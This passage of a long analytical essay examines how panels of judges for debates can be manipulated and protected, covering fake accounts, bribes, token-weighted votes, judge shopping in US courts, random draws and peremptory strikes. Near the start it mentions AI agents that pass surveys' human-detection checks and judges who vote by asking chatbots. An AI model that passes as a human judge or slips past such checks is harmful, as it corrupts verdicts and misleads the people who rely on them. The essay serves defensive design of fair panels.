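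In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With samples this small, the true rate of either error could still be about 2.4%, and the trial covered only five AI systems. Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine the tool. AI agents were probably rare on most commercial panels when Gordon's team looked, but an operator shouldn't count on this lasting. Gordon said he wouldn't confidently predict even a couple of months ahead.

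Human judges who use AI are probably a bigger problem for now. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* that 34% of participants from an online research platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. A judge who asks a chatbot which debater won will pass any test of whether she is human. If many judges ask the same chatbot, the panel has the same weakness as one made up of copies of a single model.

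People have also bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs in Facebook posts, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. The investigation found that many suspected bots were people abroad who knew little English and were filling in surveys for money.

### Bribing real judges

An attacker with no false accounts can try to buy real votes. Normally he has to pay for them, but he could get them for free if judges are paid for agreeing with the majority. An operator with no answer key may pay judges this way, hoping that each will vote honestly because she expects the others to. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that exploits this payment rule.

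Suppose a judge earns $10 if she votes with the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker wants A to win. He makes a binding promise to pay $11 to each judge who voted for A if B wins, and nothing if A wins.

| | Most others vote for B | Most others vote for A |
|---|---|---|
| She votes for B | $10 | $0 |
| She votes for A | $11 | $10 |

A judge offered the bribe earns more by voting for A, whatever she expects the others to do. If all the judges reason this way, A wins and the attacker pays nothing. This is called a P + epsilon attack because the bribe is the usual payment P plus a small amount, epsilon.

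The table leaves out the case in which her own vote decides the result. She is then in the majority and earns $10 whichever way she votes, so she has no financial reason to prefer A, but she also loses nothing by taking the bribe. This case is quite likely on a small, divided panel. If each of the other eight judges is equally likely to vote for A or B, they split 4 to 4 about 27% of the time.

In *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2*, Kleros reports attempts to bribe real jurors in a pilot of its online arbitration system, which pays jurors for agreeing with the majority. Jurors decided whether pictures showed a "doge", the dog from an internet joke, and attackers submitted pictures of cats with bribes whose payment was guaranteed by software. In the final round of one dispute, 24 of 122 votes favored the briber. Across all the guaranteed bribes, 33 of 163 votes did, or about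 20%. In another dispute, the briber won the first two rounds but lost 14 to 0 on appeal, in a third round where no bribe was offered.

These figures are encouraging, though they come from the company that designed the system. The votes also came from a small group, since only 49 addresses had deposited the tokens required to serve as jurors. Kleros suggests that its early users wanted the project to succeed and that some found the bribe too complicated to be worth understanding. Several jurors said the bribe was too small. The question was also easy, because a cat is obviously not a dog. A judge who finds the road-charge debate evenly balanced would find it much easier to take the money.

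Buterin's main remedy is to make judges put down a deposit they can lose by voting with the minority, so that a bribe has to cover the deposit too. On a contested question, though, honest judges can also lose their deposits for dissenting. It would be simpler to pay every judge the same fee however she votes. An attacker then still has to pay for the votes he buys, and he can't check that he got them if the operator never reveals individual votes.

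### Juries that count tokens

Some online systems weight votes instead of counting each voter equally. UMA, a cryptocurrency project, gives its token holders votes in proportion to their tokens when they settle disputed bets on Polymarket, a large betting site. Spreading 100 tokens over 100 accounts gives a holder no extra votes, which removes the reason for a Sybil attack, but anyone with enough money can buy influence openly. According to DL News, votes stay secret until the poll closes, and holders who vote with the minority pay a penalty.

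In March 2025 UMA had to rule on a $7 million market about whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. There was no official agreement, but Cryptonewz (2025) reported that the market's estimate for "yes" rose from 9% to 100% within about a day and that the bet was settled as "yes". *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution* (Web3 Is Going Just Great) attributed the ruling to one large holder's votes. Polymarket admitted that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds.

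A dispute among bettors that July was over a question more open to disagreement, whether an outfit worn by Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, was a suit. The token holders decided that it wasn't. The Defiant reported in *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* that all UMA tokens together were worth $95 million, while trading in this one market had reached $242 million. That comparison exaggerates the temptation to manipulate the vote, because trading volume counts the same money each time it changes hands. The concentration of votes is more worrying. The ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens used in an average vote, so if they voted together, they would need only 29% of the remaining votes to win.

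Critics told DL News that large holders could secretly bet on a market and then vote for their own side. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, said he had seen no evidence of collusion, and neither ruling proves it, since people can honestly disagree about what counts as a suit. But the system lets people judge a case they have bet on, and secret ownership makes this hard to detect.

UMA still settles such disputes. In 2026 bettors argued over how to settle a market on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May, after it disclosed a sale of 32 bitcoin in the last days of the month. The Block reported in *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* that 98.6% of voting power supported "no". The vote doesn't show that nearly everyone believed "no" was correct, because a holder who expects "no" to win pays a penalty for voting "yes".

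### Keeping false judges out

The most direct defence is proof of personhood, which gives each human one credential, perhaps after a passport check or an iris scan. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* concludes, following Douceur, that only trusted certification could eliminate Sybil attacks, and that it requires an authority that can ensure nobody gets two certificates. A strong check also excludes people who lack documents or don't want to hand over their data, and it doesn't stop a judge from selling her account afterwards or asking a chatbot how to vote. Requiring an email address or phone number is less intrusive, but it only makes each false account more expensive.

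Inviting judges works while the operator knows them personally. Once judges can invite others, the pool has the same weakness as vouching, and it may also fill with judges from one camp, since people tend to invite friends who agree with them.

Questions with known answers catch careless judges and crude bots. Westwood's agent shows that they can't be relied on to catch a good AI system. They also won't catch a bribed human, who can answer every test question correctly and still vote as agreed in the targeted debate.

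Probation is better. If a new account's votes don't count for three months, an attacker has to plan ahead and keep his accounts active long enough to build up a record, and Rothschild and colleagues say that kind of long-term record is hard to fake. He could still buy established accounts. The operator also has to decide what counts as good behaviour during probation, and if the standard is agreement with past verdicts, the pool will gradually lose its honest dissenters.

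Every panel should allow each account only one vote per debate, though this doesn't stop one person from voting with 21 accounts. Limiting each account's total votes across debates means that a long campaign needs more accounts. With a limit of ten, for example, 1,000 false votes require 100 accounts. Huang and colleagues suggest that a site could set its limit at the number of actions a typical user takes, but that would also restrict about half the honest users.

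The operator can also look for suspicious voting. On Chatbot Arena, Huang and colleagues could detect an attacker who voted at random whenever his model wasn't in the comparison, but not one who followed the public ranking. When Min and colleagues discarded votes for models that were expected to lose, the attacker still gained six places or more. These methods require some idea of what a normal vote looks like. On a contested question, an honest judge may side with the same camp every time, so a filter would have trouble telling her from a false judge. A bridging rule at least stops a bloc that votes only one way from winning, although coordinated raters may learn to imitate both camps.

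The strongest option is to draw judges at random from a verified register, such as an electoral roll, instead of accepting volunteers, so that an attacker can't choose to join a particular panel. If he controls 1% of the names, a nine-judge panel would contain 0.09 of his judges on average. But this assumes that everyone asked agrees to serve. If only 5% of honest people accept and all of his do, his judges make up about 17% of those available, just enough to cancel a 60 to 40 majority among honest judges. If half the honest people accept, his share falls to 2%. It may therefore be worth spending more on pay and reminders than on another identity check.

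## Assigning judges to debates

The verdict on a contested question depends on which judges hear the debate, even if every account in the pool belongs to a different honest person. Judge shopping means steering a case to a judge one expects to be favourable. American federal courts have struggled with it for years, and their usual remedy, random assignment, has worked better in some places than in others.

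### How plaintiffs chose their judge in Amarillo and Waco

Nearly all of the 94 federal trial courts in the United States, called districts, assign cases by some kind of random draw. But many districts are split into divisions, and the draw often includes only the judges of the division where the plaintiff filed. If that division has one judge, the plaintiff knows in advance who will hear the case.

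Amarillo, in the Northern District of Texas, is the best-known example. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, pointed out in a letter published by Senate Democrats (2023) that the district had twelve active judges but that every case filed in Amarillo went to Matthew Kacsmaryk. The Texas Lawbook quoted Schumer as saying that Texas had sued the Biden administration at least 29 times in Texas federal courts, including seven times in Amarillo but never in Austin, where the state's attorney general has his office. Kacsmaryk's rulings could apply to the whole country, as when he suspended federal approval of the abortion pill mifepristone.

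In 2018, Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became the only federal judge in Waco, in the Western District of Texas, and he publicly invited patent cases. *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024) reports that Waco had received about three patent cases a quarter in the year before he arrived. By 2020 it was receiving more than 20% of all US patent cases, and in 2021 it received 25%.

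In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that patent cases filed in Waco be assigned at random among twelve judges. Albright's share of new cases fell from 100% to 11%. Ganglmair and colleagues estimate that plaintiffs filed 71% fewer cases there, or 22 a month instead of 76, so most plaintiffs had evidently chosen Waco to get Albright as their judge.

However, these figures leave out cases that shared a patent with one already pending, because those could be assigned without the draw. Mondaq's *The Impact of New Patent Litigation Assignments Rules* counted all new patent filings in Waco and found that Albright still got nearly half of them in the first seven months. RPX's *Judge Albright Still Gets Most West Texas Patent Cases* reported that the court was sending him cases related to those he already had. Bloomberg Law's *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn't Materialize* reported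 that patent filings across the district fell only from 82 to 64 a month. The lottery greatly reduced judge shopping where it applied, but a large part of the docket was exempt.

### The 2024 policy and the courts that went their own way

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, tried to stop plaintiffs from choosing their judge by filing in a single-judge division. The policy, which Van Tatenhove (2024) sent to judges in *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts*, says that courts "should apply district-wide assignment" to suits that seek to block or compel enforcement of a state law statewide or a federal law nationwide. Other cases can still go to a single-judge division.

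The policy uses "should" because each district controls its own assignments. The Northern District of Texas declined to adopt it within weeks. According to KERA's *North Texas federal court won't adopt guidelines to curb judge shopping* (2024), Chief Judge David Godbey wrote that the district was too large for random assignment to be practical. Schumer replied that the policy covered only certain civil cases. Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell called the recommendations "half-baked".

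Since then, two neighbouring districts have moved in opposite directions. At the end of 2024 the Northern District of Texas put one judge in charge of every case in three divisions (Bloomberg Law, *Sole Judge to Hear All Cases in Three North Texas Divisions*, 2025). In March 2025 the Eastern District spread the cases filed in Sherman over six judges instead of two, but the original two still take a third each, according to Casady's *EDTX Chief Judge Mazzant Carves Up Sherman Docket* (2025).

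A random draw can also be fairly predictable. Under the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 3-359* (2026), ten judges share the civil cases filed in Dallas, and none has more than a 12% chance of getting any one case. But the same district's *Special Order No. 3-347* (2022) for Fort Worth gave two judges 45% each and a third 10%. A plaintiff who would be happy with either of the first two had a 90% chance of getting one of them.

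In July 2026 the Republican senator Eric Schmitt announced a bill to require random assignment and stop chief judges from influencing who hears high-profile cases. Miller (2026) explains in *GOP senator unveils BOASBERG Act to stop 'rogue' judges* that the bill targets James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. Bublé (2026) reports in *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* that court observers doubted it would make much difference. The bill had not become law by 31 October, when Moise (2026) described it in *Scandal pe repartizarea dosarelor în SUA*. Each party now objects to judge shopping in the courts where it expects to lose.

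### The case for local and specialist judges

Assigning cases locally spares witnesses and lawyers from traveling across a district that may cover fifty counties, and it gives a local dispute a local judge. The Judicial Conference accepted these reasons for ordinary cases. But its committee thought that proximity mattered less when a ruling would affect a whole state or the whole country, as U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) explains.

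Waco's defenders based their argument on expertise. Curriden (2022), in *Patent Lawyers*, reported their view that the order ending the concentration of patent cases there was unfair and misguided. Most judges dislike patent cases because they are technical and slow, while Albright wanted them and handled them quickly. Ganglmair and colleagues, in a study partly funded by a technology trade association, confirmed that he scheduled trials relatively early. They also found that owners of valuable but relatively weak patents were especially likely to leave once they could no longer count on getting him, which suggests that expertise was not the whole attraction. Even if his expertise was a good reason to send him patent cases, only the plaintiff got to choose him.

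The operator can send a transcript anywhere, so the judges' location doesn't matter, but their expertise still does. A debate about the road charge, for example, might go better with judges who understand traffic forecasts. The operator can keep most of this benefit by drawing at random from the judges who meet a stated qualification. It should set the qualification before it knows which questions are coming, because "experience in transport planning" and "experience running a shop in the suburbs" would both sound reasonable but produce quite different panels.

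### Getting a second draw

Plaintiffs who can't choose their judge may try to get a different one by refiling. Fackrell (2026), in *Judge Shopping & Schedule A (Guest Blog Post)*, describes this practice in Chicago, where some intellectual-property owners sue large groups of defendants together. A plaintiff that draws an unwelcome judge drops all but one of the defendants, then files a new case against the others to draw another judge. Some plaintiffs repeat this until they get a judge they want. When questioned, some have said they were only adapting to judges' different views on whether so many defendants belong in one suit.

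In January 2026, Judge Blakey in Chicago permanently dismissed one of these suits. The plaintiff had already tried three times, before two other judges, to sue the same defendants together, and had given up each time. Blakey called the tactic a "willful abuse of the judicial process" but imposed no further penalty. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Greer Burns Law Firm Sanctioned for "Willfully Abusive" and "Egregious" SAD Scheme* (2026) expresses doubt that this will deter anyone, which seems right, because a plaintiff who gets caught loses only that suit.

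Rules that keep similar cases together give the parties another way to influence which judge they get. In October 2026 the Justice Department sued California over ballots from suspected noncitizens. RedState's *DOJ's CA Noncitizen Voting Case Moves From Trump-Appointed Judge to Fierce Critic* (2026) reported that each side named a different earlier case as related, each before a different judge. The court first gave the new case to a third judge, then moved it within a day to the judge whose case California had named. He had dismissed a Justice Department suit against the state in January. RedState is a partisan outlet and thought the two cases too different to be related, but any rule of this kind requires someone to decide which cases are similar.

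### Were the random panels random?

Federal appeals courts, called circuits, hear cases in panels of three judges, and several say they form these panels at random. Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, tested this on 10,364 panels from all twelve regional circuits between 2008 and 2013. They simulated random panels 100,000 times, with each judge sitting about as often as she really had, and compared the number of Republican appointees on the real and simulated panels. Four circuits differed from chance at the 10% significance level. The table shows one of the larger gaps in each.

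| Circuit | All panels | Republican appointees on the panel | Actual panels | Expected panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. | 510 | 2 | 240 | 261 |
| Second | 1,332 | 0 | 191 | 213 |
| Eighth | 841 | 2 | 379 | 350 |
| Ninth | 2,301 | 0 | 505 | 442 |

The departures from random assignment were modest. In the Ninth Circuit, the largest and clearest case, 21.9% of panels had no Republican appointee, compared with 19.2% expected by chance. The departures also varied in direction, since the Second Circuit had fewer one-party panels than expected. Chilton and Levy alleged no improper motive and thought that holidays, recusals and the preferences of semi-retired judges could explain the results.

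An earlier draft had claimed much more. Corrigan-Gibbs and Winstein (2014), in *Some of the math in the November 8, 2014 draft*, pointed out that the draft used twelve tests on each circuit, each with up to a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, a random circuit would fail at least one of them 72% of the time. On average, more than eight of the twelve circuits would look suspicious by chance, and the draft had found seven. The published version used one test per circuit, and four or more of these tests would fail by chance less than 3% of the time.

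Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Chilton and Levy's main analysis counts three panels when a court draws three judges once and they sit together for three days. When Chilton and Levy removed repeats within a week, 6,675 panels remained, only the Second and Ninth Circuits stood out, and the overall result was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.36). They prefer the first count because keeping a panel together for longer is itself a departure from randomness. But counting one draw three times exaggerates the evidence that the draw was biased. Even in the second count, a result as strong as the Ninth Circuit's (p = 0.01) would appear somewhere among twelve random circuits about one time in eight.

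Interviews provide better evidence. Levy spoke to 35 judges and senior administrators in five circuits and concluded that strictly random selection was "a myth", in a passage quoted in *Are panels really random?* (2017). Her *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* argues that there can be valid reasons to depart from it. Wiggin and Dana's *How Fair Are Appellate Panel Selections* recounts how Elbert Tuttle, the Fifth Circuit's chief judge in the 1960s, made sure that at least two liberal judges sat on each panel to enforce desegregation. An operator who controlled debate assignments could do the same for a cause it considered just as good.

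### What retries are worth in a debate

All these tactics would work on a debate panel. Suppose the sponsor, meaning whoever brings the question, wants answer A to win. If it can choose which group of judges hears the road charge question, it can pick a suburban group, much as litigants file in Amarillo to get a favorable judge. If the operator publishes a rota, the sponsor can wait for a week when friendly judges are on duty. If it sees the panel before the debate, it can withdraw and come back later. If it sees the verdict before it has to say whether the debate counts, it can call a loss a test and run the debate again.

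If the chance of a favourable panel is q on each independent draw, the chance of getting at least one in n draws is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.3, it rises quickly:

| Draws | Chance of at least one favourable panel |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.97 |

A panel that favours debater A can still vote against A. Suppose 30% of panels are favourable and vote for A 80% of the time, while the rest do so 40% of the time. With one randomly drawn panel, A's chance of winning is 0.52. If A's sponsor can reject up to four panels before the debate, the chance rises to 0.73. If the sponsor can instead see each verdict and rerun the debate with a new panel until A wins, the chance of a win within five runs is 0.97. Hiding the panel until the debate is over therefore isn't enough if the sponsor can conceal losing verdicts.

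Refiling a lawsuit costs money and annoys judges, whereas rerunning a debate may cost only the judges' pay, or almost nothing if the judges are AI models. The operator can also select verdicts by accident, by rerunning debates whose verdicts look odd and keeping the verdicts that look sensible. One fresh panel, drawn after the sponsor has stopped rerunning the debate, would vote for A only 52% of the time, but this safeguard works only if the sponsor can't choose among fresh panels too.

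### A procedure for the operator

The operator should first register the question publicly, before anyone knows who will judge it. The entry should contain the exact wording, the answers, the size of the panel, the aggregation rule and the number of runs. If the sponsor later submits a slightly reworded version, it should count as another run of the original question. Someone who doesn't know how the earlier panel voted should decide whether two questions are the same.

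The operator should then draw the panel in a way that outsiders can check. It can publish a numbered list of eligible judges under code names, a formula for turning a random number into a panel, and the future event that will supply the number, such as a particular national lottery draw. It should also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the real names, so that an auditor can later confirm that nobody swapped them. After the lottery, anyone can work out which code names should be on the panel. The real names stay private because publishing them would tell an attacker whom to bribe. The operator can also delay the draw until the debate is over, so that the debaters don't know who will judge them.

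Courts often assign judges from a deck of cards, physical or electronic, which spreads the work evenly but becomes predictable as the deck runs out. If nine judges have one card each and eight cards have been drawn, anyone who kept count knows who is next. The federal trial court in Washington restricts access to its decks for this kind of reason, according to the rules quoted in Law & Crime's *Venezuelan man suing over illegal deportation to CECOT draws judge*. Drawing from the full list each time avoids the problem, though some judges will get more work than others.

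A fair draw can still produce a lopsided panel. *Ending the Reign of Slot Machine Justice* (Hasday, 2000) argues that random assignment makes winning an appeal depend too much on luck. If a large pool is evenly divided between two camps, a nine-judge panel drawn at random will have at least seven judges from one camp 18% of the time. A larger panel reduces this risk. Drawing a fixed number of judges from each camp also reduces it, but the operator then has to decide which camp each judge belongs to.

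After the draw, neither the sponsor nor a debater should be able to withdraw. If either refuses to continue, the operator can record a loss for its answer. Someone who doesn't know the panel or the verdict should be able to cancel debates that go wrong for innocent reasons, such as a corrupted transcript. If a judge falls ill, the next person on a reserve list from the same draw should replace her, because an operator free to choose replacements could gradually rebuild the panel. The registered rules should also specify whether each side may strike a few judges.

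Every run, including cancelled ones, should get a consecutive number and appear in the public log, so that a missing result leaves a visible gap. Multiple runs do little harm if they all count. In the example above, if the verdict goes to the answer that wins most of five runs, A's chance of winning is 0.54 instead of 0.97.

The operator should also test the log for departures from chance, using one statistic chosen in advance, such as the share of panels with a camp X majority. Each draw should count once. The operator should record both the judges drawn and those who served. Chilton and Levy had only the panels that sat, so they couldn't separate the original draw from later changes. The log should also list every assignment that bypassed the draw. In Waco, for example, including the related cases raised Albright's share from 11% to nearly half.

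If 30% of panels should favour A but 40% do, the test needs about 170 draws to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a departure as small as the Ninth Circuit's would take about 1,700 draws. The test can therefore reveal a persistent bias in the assignments, but showing that someone rigged the panel for a particular debate requires the published lottery number.

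## Letting the parties remove judges

A fair random draw can still give one side judges it would rather not face. In American jury trials, each side can remove a few prospective jurors without giving a reason, using what are called peremptory challenges, or strikes. Strikes are supposed to remove the people most biased towards either side, and a losing party that had some say over the jury has less to complain about. Both reasons for allowing strikes could apply to a debate panel.

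### How lawyers pick a jury

Kostyshak and Sukhatme (2025), in *Down to the Last Strike*, describe the process in Florida, where juries have six members except in capital cases:

1. The court summons people from a list of those with a driving licence or state identity card.
2. An administrator sends a random group of them to a courtroom in a random order.
3. The judge and then the lawyers question them, with both sides present. This stage is called voir dire.
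4. The judge removes people for cause, meaning that they can't be impartial or that serving would be a serious hardship. Lawyers can request these removals but have to give a reason.
5. Each side may strike up to three people in minor cases, six in most felony cases, and ten if the defendant could get life imprisonment.
6. The first six people left form the jury.

In one large Florida county, 36% of the people in jury pools were excused for cause, mostly at the judge's initiative, and the two sides struck another 21%. Only 20% ended up on a jury.

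Courts use two main procedures for letting lawyers strike potential jurors. In a struck-jury procedure, the lawyers question all the potential jurors before they strike anyone. Under strike-and-replace, they see one person or a small group at a time and must decide without knowing who comes next. Florida's procedure is closer to the struck-jury kind, because both sides already know who would replace each person they strike.

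### What happens when both sides strike

Suppose an operator wants five judges for the road-charge debate and lists nine, and each debater may strike two. If both debaters know every judge's chance of voting for A, debater A strikes the two judges least likely to vote for A, and debater B strikes the two most likely to. The table shows this for the evenly divided judges from the first section and for a lopsided list on which seven judges lean towards A.

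| List | B strikes | A strikes | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.50, 0.25, 0.20 |
| Lopsided | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 |

In both cases, the strikes remove the judges at both extremes and leave the median judge. On the balanced list, each camp keeps two judges and A's chance of winning a majority is 50%, the same as with five judges drawn at random. On the lopsided list, the strikes remove both judges who leaned against A. A random draw of five would include at least one of them five times out of six, and A would win 73% of the time. After the strikes, A wins 84% of the time.

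Equal strikes therefore help the larger camp, because each camp loses the same number of judges and the smaller one has fewer to lose. This can happen even when the population is evenly divided, since a random list often isn't. If the operator lists 15 judges to fill nine seats and the list splits 10 to 5, three strikes by each side leave a panel of 7 to 2. Allowing each side three strikes raises the chance of a panel at least that lopsided from 18% to 30%, according to a formula in Moro and Van der Linden (2021), *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation*.

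In *Peremptory Challenges and Jury Selection*, Flanagan (2015) showed that the two most common American strike procedures make it more likely that every juror comes from the same side. He also proved that no strike procedure can unambiguously make such juries less likely.

Strike-and-replace requires more guesswork. In 1978 Brams and Davis worked out that the best strategy is for the defense to strike jurors whose chance of voting to convict is above a threshold, and for the prosecution to strike those below a threshold of its own. Both thresholds depend on how many seats and strikes are left. A lawyer with few strikes left may accept a somewhat hostile juror to save a strike for someone worse.

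Moro and Van der Linden give an example in which one juror is chosen and each side has one strike. A tenth of the population belongs to a minority whose members' chances of voting to convict are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Everyone else's are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Under the struck-jury procedure, both sides see three people, and the prosecutor always strikes the one least likely to convict. A minority juror can serve only if at least two of the three belong to the minority, which happens about 3% of the time. Under strike-and-replace, the prosecutor should strike anyone below 0.619 in the first round, because the next person will probably be better. After using that strike, the prosecutor can't remove the next person, who may belong to the minority. Minority jurors get the seat 6.6% of the time, compared with 10% under a random draw.

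They also simulated juries of twelve with six strikes for each side:

| Juries with at least one | Random draw | Strike-and-replace | Struck jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror from the tenth of the population least likely to convict | Over 70% | 27–29% | Under 1% |
| Minority juror, groups far apart | 71.9% | 17.1% | 2.3% |
| Minority juror, groups close together | 71.9% | 66.5% | 64.5% |

In the last two rows, the minority makes up 10% of the population. The struck-jury procedure is much better at removing extreme jurors, but when the groups are far apart it also removes nearly all the minority jurors, because they are the extreme ones.

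These models assume that both sides know each juror's leaning, but lawyers in real trials have to guess. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009) found that in 277 civil trials, strikes were related to jurors' race and ethnicity, but the two sides' strikes cancelled out and had no overall effect on the jury's makeup.

### Can anyone spot a hostile juror?

Scientific jury selection, the use of surveys and statistics to choose jurors, is usually traced to a 1972 trial in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The government had accused a group of anti-war activists of conspiring to kidnap Henry Kissinger, then the president's national security adviser. The sociologist Jay Schulman and his colleagues surveyed local people to find which traits went with sympathy for the defence, and the defence used the results when choosing jurors. The jury deadlocked on the conspiracy charges, with most members favouring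 acquittal. The outcome made the method famous, but nobody knows how a jury chosen without it would have voted.

Zeisel and Diamond studied that question in 12 other trials, all federal criminal cases, for *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict* (1978). They asked the people whom the lawyers had struck to stay in court and vote at the end. They combined these votes with information about the real jury's first ballot to estimate how the first twelve eligible people would have voted if the lawyers had struck nobody. They then used records from 225 earlier trials to convert first ballots into probable verdicts.

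In seven trials, the strikes barely changed the chance of a conviction. In the other five, they reduced it by 13 to 72 percentage points. The largest change came in the trial of a politician accused of extortion, where the estimated chance of conviction fell from 84% to 12%. The jury acquitted him, and the judge thought the verdict had no merit.

However, the lawyers weren't good at choosing whom to strike. Zeisel and Diamond scored them from −100 for the worst possible strikes to +100 for the best, with 0 for leaving the balance of opinion unchanged. Defence lawyers averaged +17 and prosecutors −0.5. On the first ballot, 66% of the people they struck voted guilty, compared with 61% of the real jurors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the politician's trial, the defence scored only +19, but the prosecutor scored −61, which means he had mostly removed people who would have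 voted to convict. The 72-point figure is approximate because twelve trials is a small sample and some votes are estimates.

Unequal skill at striking judges matters on a debate panel too. If debater A strikes the two judges on the balanced list who are least likely to vote for it, and debater B strikes two of the remaining seven at random, A's chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.72. Giving both sides the same number of strikes is therefore fair only if they are about equally good at using them.

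Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, tested consultants more directly. They recruited 410 mock jurors online, asked about their backgrounds and attitudes, and had them decide a case about an employee who claimed unfair dismissal. Three professional consultants read the questionnaires and predicted which side each person would favour. On a test set of 137 people, the consultants' majority prediction was right 69.3% of the time. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, was trained on the other 273 people and was right 81.8% of the time on the test set.

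Always guessing the more common verdict would have been right about 57% of the time, which is a fairer baseline than a coin toss. The consultants beat it by 12 percentage points and the random forest by 25. The study covers one civil case, and the mock jurors read a summary on their own and never deliberated. The random forest was also trained on data from hundreds of people who had already decided the same case, which trial lawyers rarely have.

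Even an accurate reading of jurors' leanings may not predict the verdict, because the evidence matters more. *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition* used data on felony trials in four state courts. Higher-income and more religious jurors were more sympathetic to the prosecution, while Black jurors were more sympathetic to the defence. Verdicts reflected these leanings, but the strength of the evidence explained more of the variation in verdicts than the makeup of the jury did. According to *Jury Decision Making*, a review of 45 years of research, judges and juries agreed on the verdict in 78% of 3,500 trials, as one would expect if the evidence settles most cases. Leanings probably matter more on questions that the facts alone can't settle.

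### Why composition can matter anyway

*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2012) found that the makeup of the jury made a large difference, even if lawyers are poor at spotting hostile jurors and the evidence usually decides the case. The study covered nearly 800 trials in two Florida counties, according to a 2014 Marginal Revolution blog post with the same title. The courts drew pools of about 30 people at random, so chance determined whether a pool had any Black members. When the pool was all white, juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When it included at least one Black person, the gap disappeared.

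Other studies support this. Flanagan (2018), in *Race, Gender, and Juries*, found that North Carolina juries drawn from pools with more white men were more likely to convict Black men relative to white men, while juries drawn from pools with more Black men were more likely to acquit. In 567 Florida cases, Kostyshak and Sukhatme compared defendants whose lawyers used every strike with defendants whose lawyers used all but one, reasoning that a lawyer who runs out of strikes probably disliked the pool. Defendants whose lawyers ran out were about 12 percentage points more likely to be convicted.

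Weak lawyers might both use more strikes and lose more cases, which would produce the same pattern. Controlling for the lawyers' experience and law school made little difference to the estimates. When Kostyshak and Sukhatme allowed for differences between individual lawyers, the estimates were about as large but often not statistically significant, so weak lawyers remain a possible explanation.

Composition can matter this much even though individual jurors are hard to predict, mainly because small leanings add up. Suppose suburban judges each have a 45% chance of voting for the road charge and judges in the centre each have a 55% chance. Someone who predicted each vote from the judge's address would be right only 55% of the time, and where judges live would explain just 1% of the variation in their votes. But a panel of nine suburban judges would approve the charge 38% of the time, compared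 with 62% for a panel of nine from the centre.

Lawyers also notice things that researchers don't measure. The 12-point effect barely changed when Kostyshak and Sukhatme controlled for the pool's race, sex, age, income and political party, so the lawyers may have been responding to differences among people who match on those traits. A lawyer who misjudges many individuals may still recognise a bad pool, because some of the mistakes cancel out.

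Strikes can let a member of the jury pool affect the verdict without serving on the jury. In the Florida study of all-white pools, the gap disappeared when the pool included a Black member, even if that person never served. One possible reason is that a prosecutor who strikes that person has one fewer strike to use on white jurors who might favour the defendant.

### Why some courts have abolished strikes

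The United Kingdom abolished strikes in 1988, and Arizona's Supreme Court ordered an end to them in August 2021. The main complaint in the United States is that strikes keep minorities off juries. The US Supreme Court has banned strikes based on race or sex, but Moro and Van der Linden note that the ban is hard to enforce because a lawyer can nearly always think of another reason.

The American Society of Trial Consultants' *ASTC Position Paper on the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* opposes abolition and argues that courts have better ways to deal with bias. The society's members help lawyers choose juries, so they have a stake in the outcome. *The Challenge of Peremptory Challenges* (Schwartz and Schwartz, 1996) argues more persuasively that removing people with extreme views makes it easier to reach a unanimous verdict, which most American criminal juries must do. That argument doesn't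 apply to a debate panel that decides by majority. It has some force under a bridging rule, where a few judges who won't change their votes can prevent a verdict, but strikes could also remove every judge in the smaller camp.

### Choosing a rule for debate panels

The simplest option is to allow no removals. The operator then needs only nine judges to fill nine seats, and neither debater can shape the panel. But a judge who works for the company that would collect the road charge would stay on the panel.

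Removal for cause solves this problem if the grounds are narrow. The operator should publish them in advance and limit them to things like a financial stake or a personal connection to a party. Opinions shouldn't count, because every judge has some leaning on a contested question. Being affected by the policy in ordinary ways shouldn't count either, since excluding everyone who drives into the city would leave a panel of people who don't drive. Someone independent should decide each request and record the reason. In the Florida county, more people were removed for cause than through strikes, which suggests that this person would have considerable power.

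The operator could also allow equal blind strikes, where both sides get the same list of judges and strike the same number without seeing each other's choices. With three strikes each, the operator has to recruit 15 judges to be sure of nine, which costs two-thirds more than recruiting nine. Neither side can react to the other's strikes, but the larger camp keeps its advantage, as does the side that is better at predicting how judges will vote.

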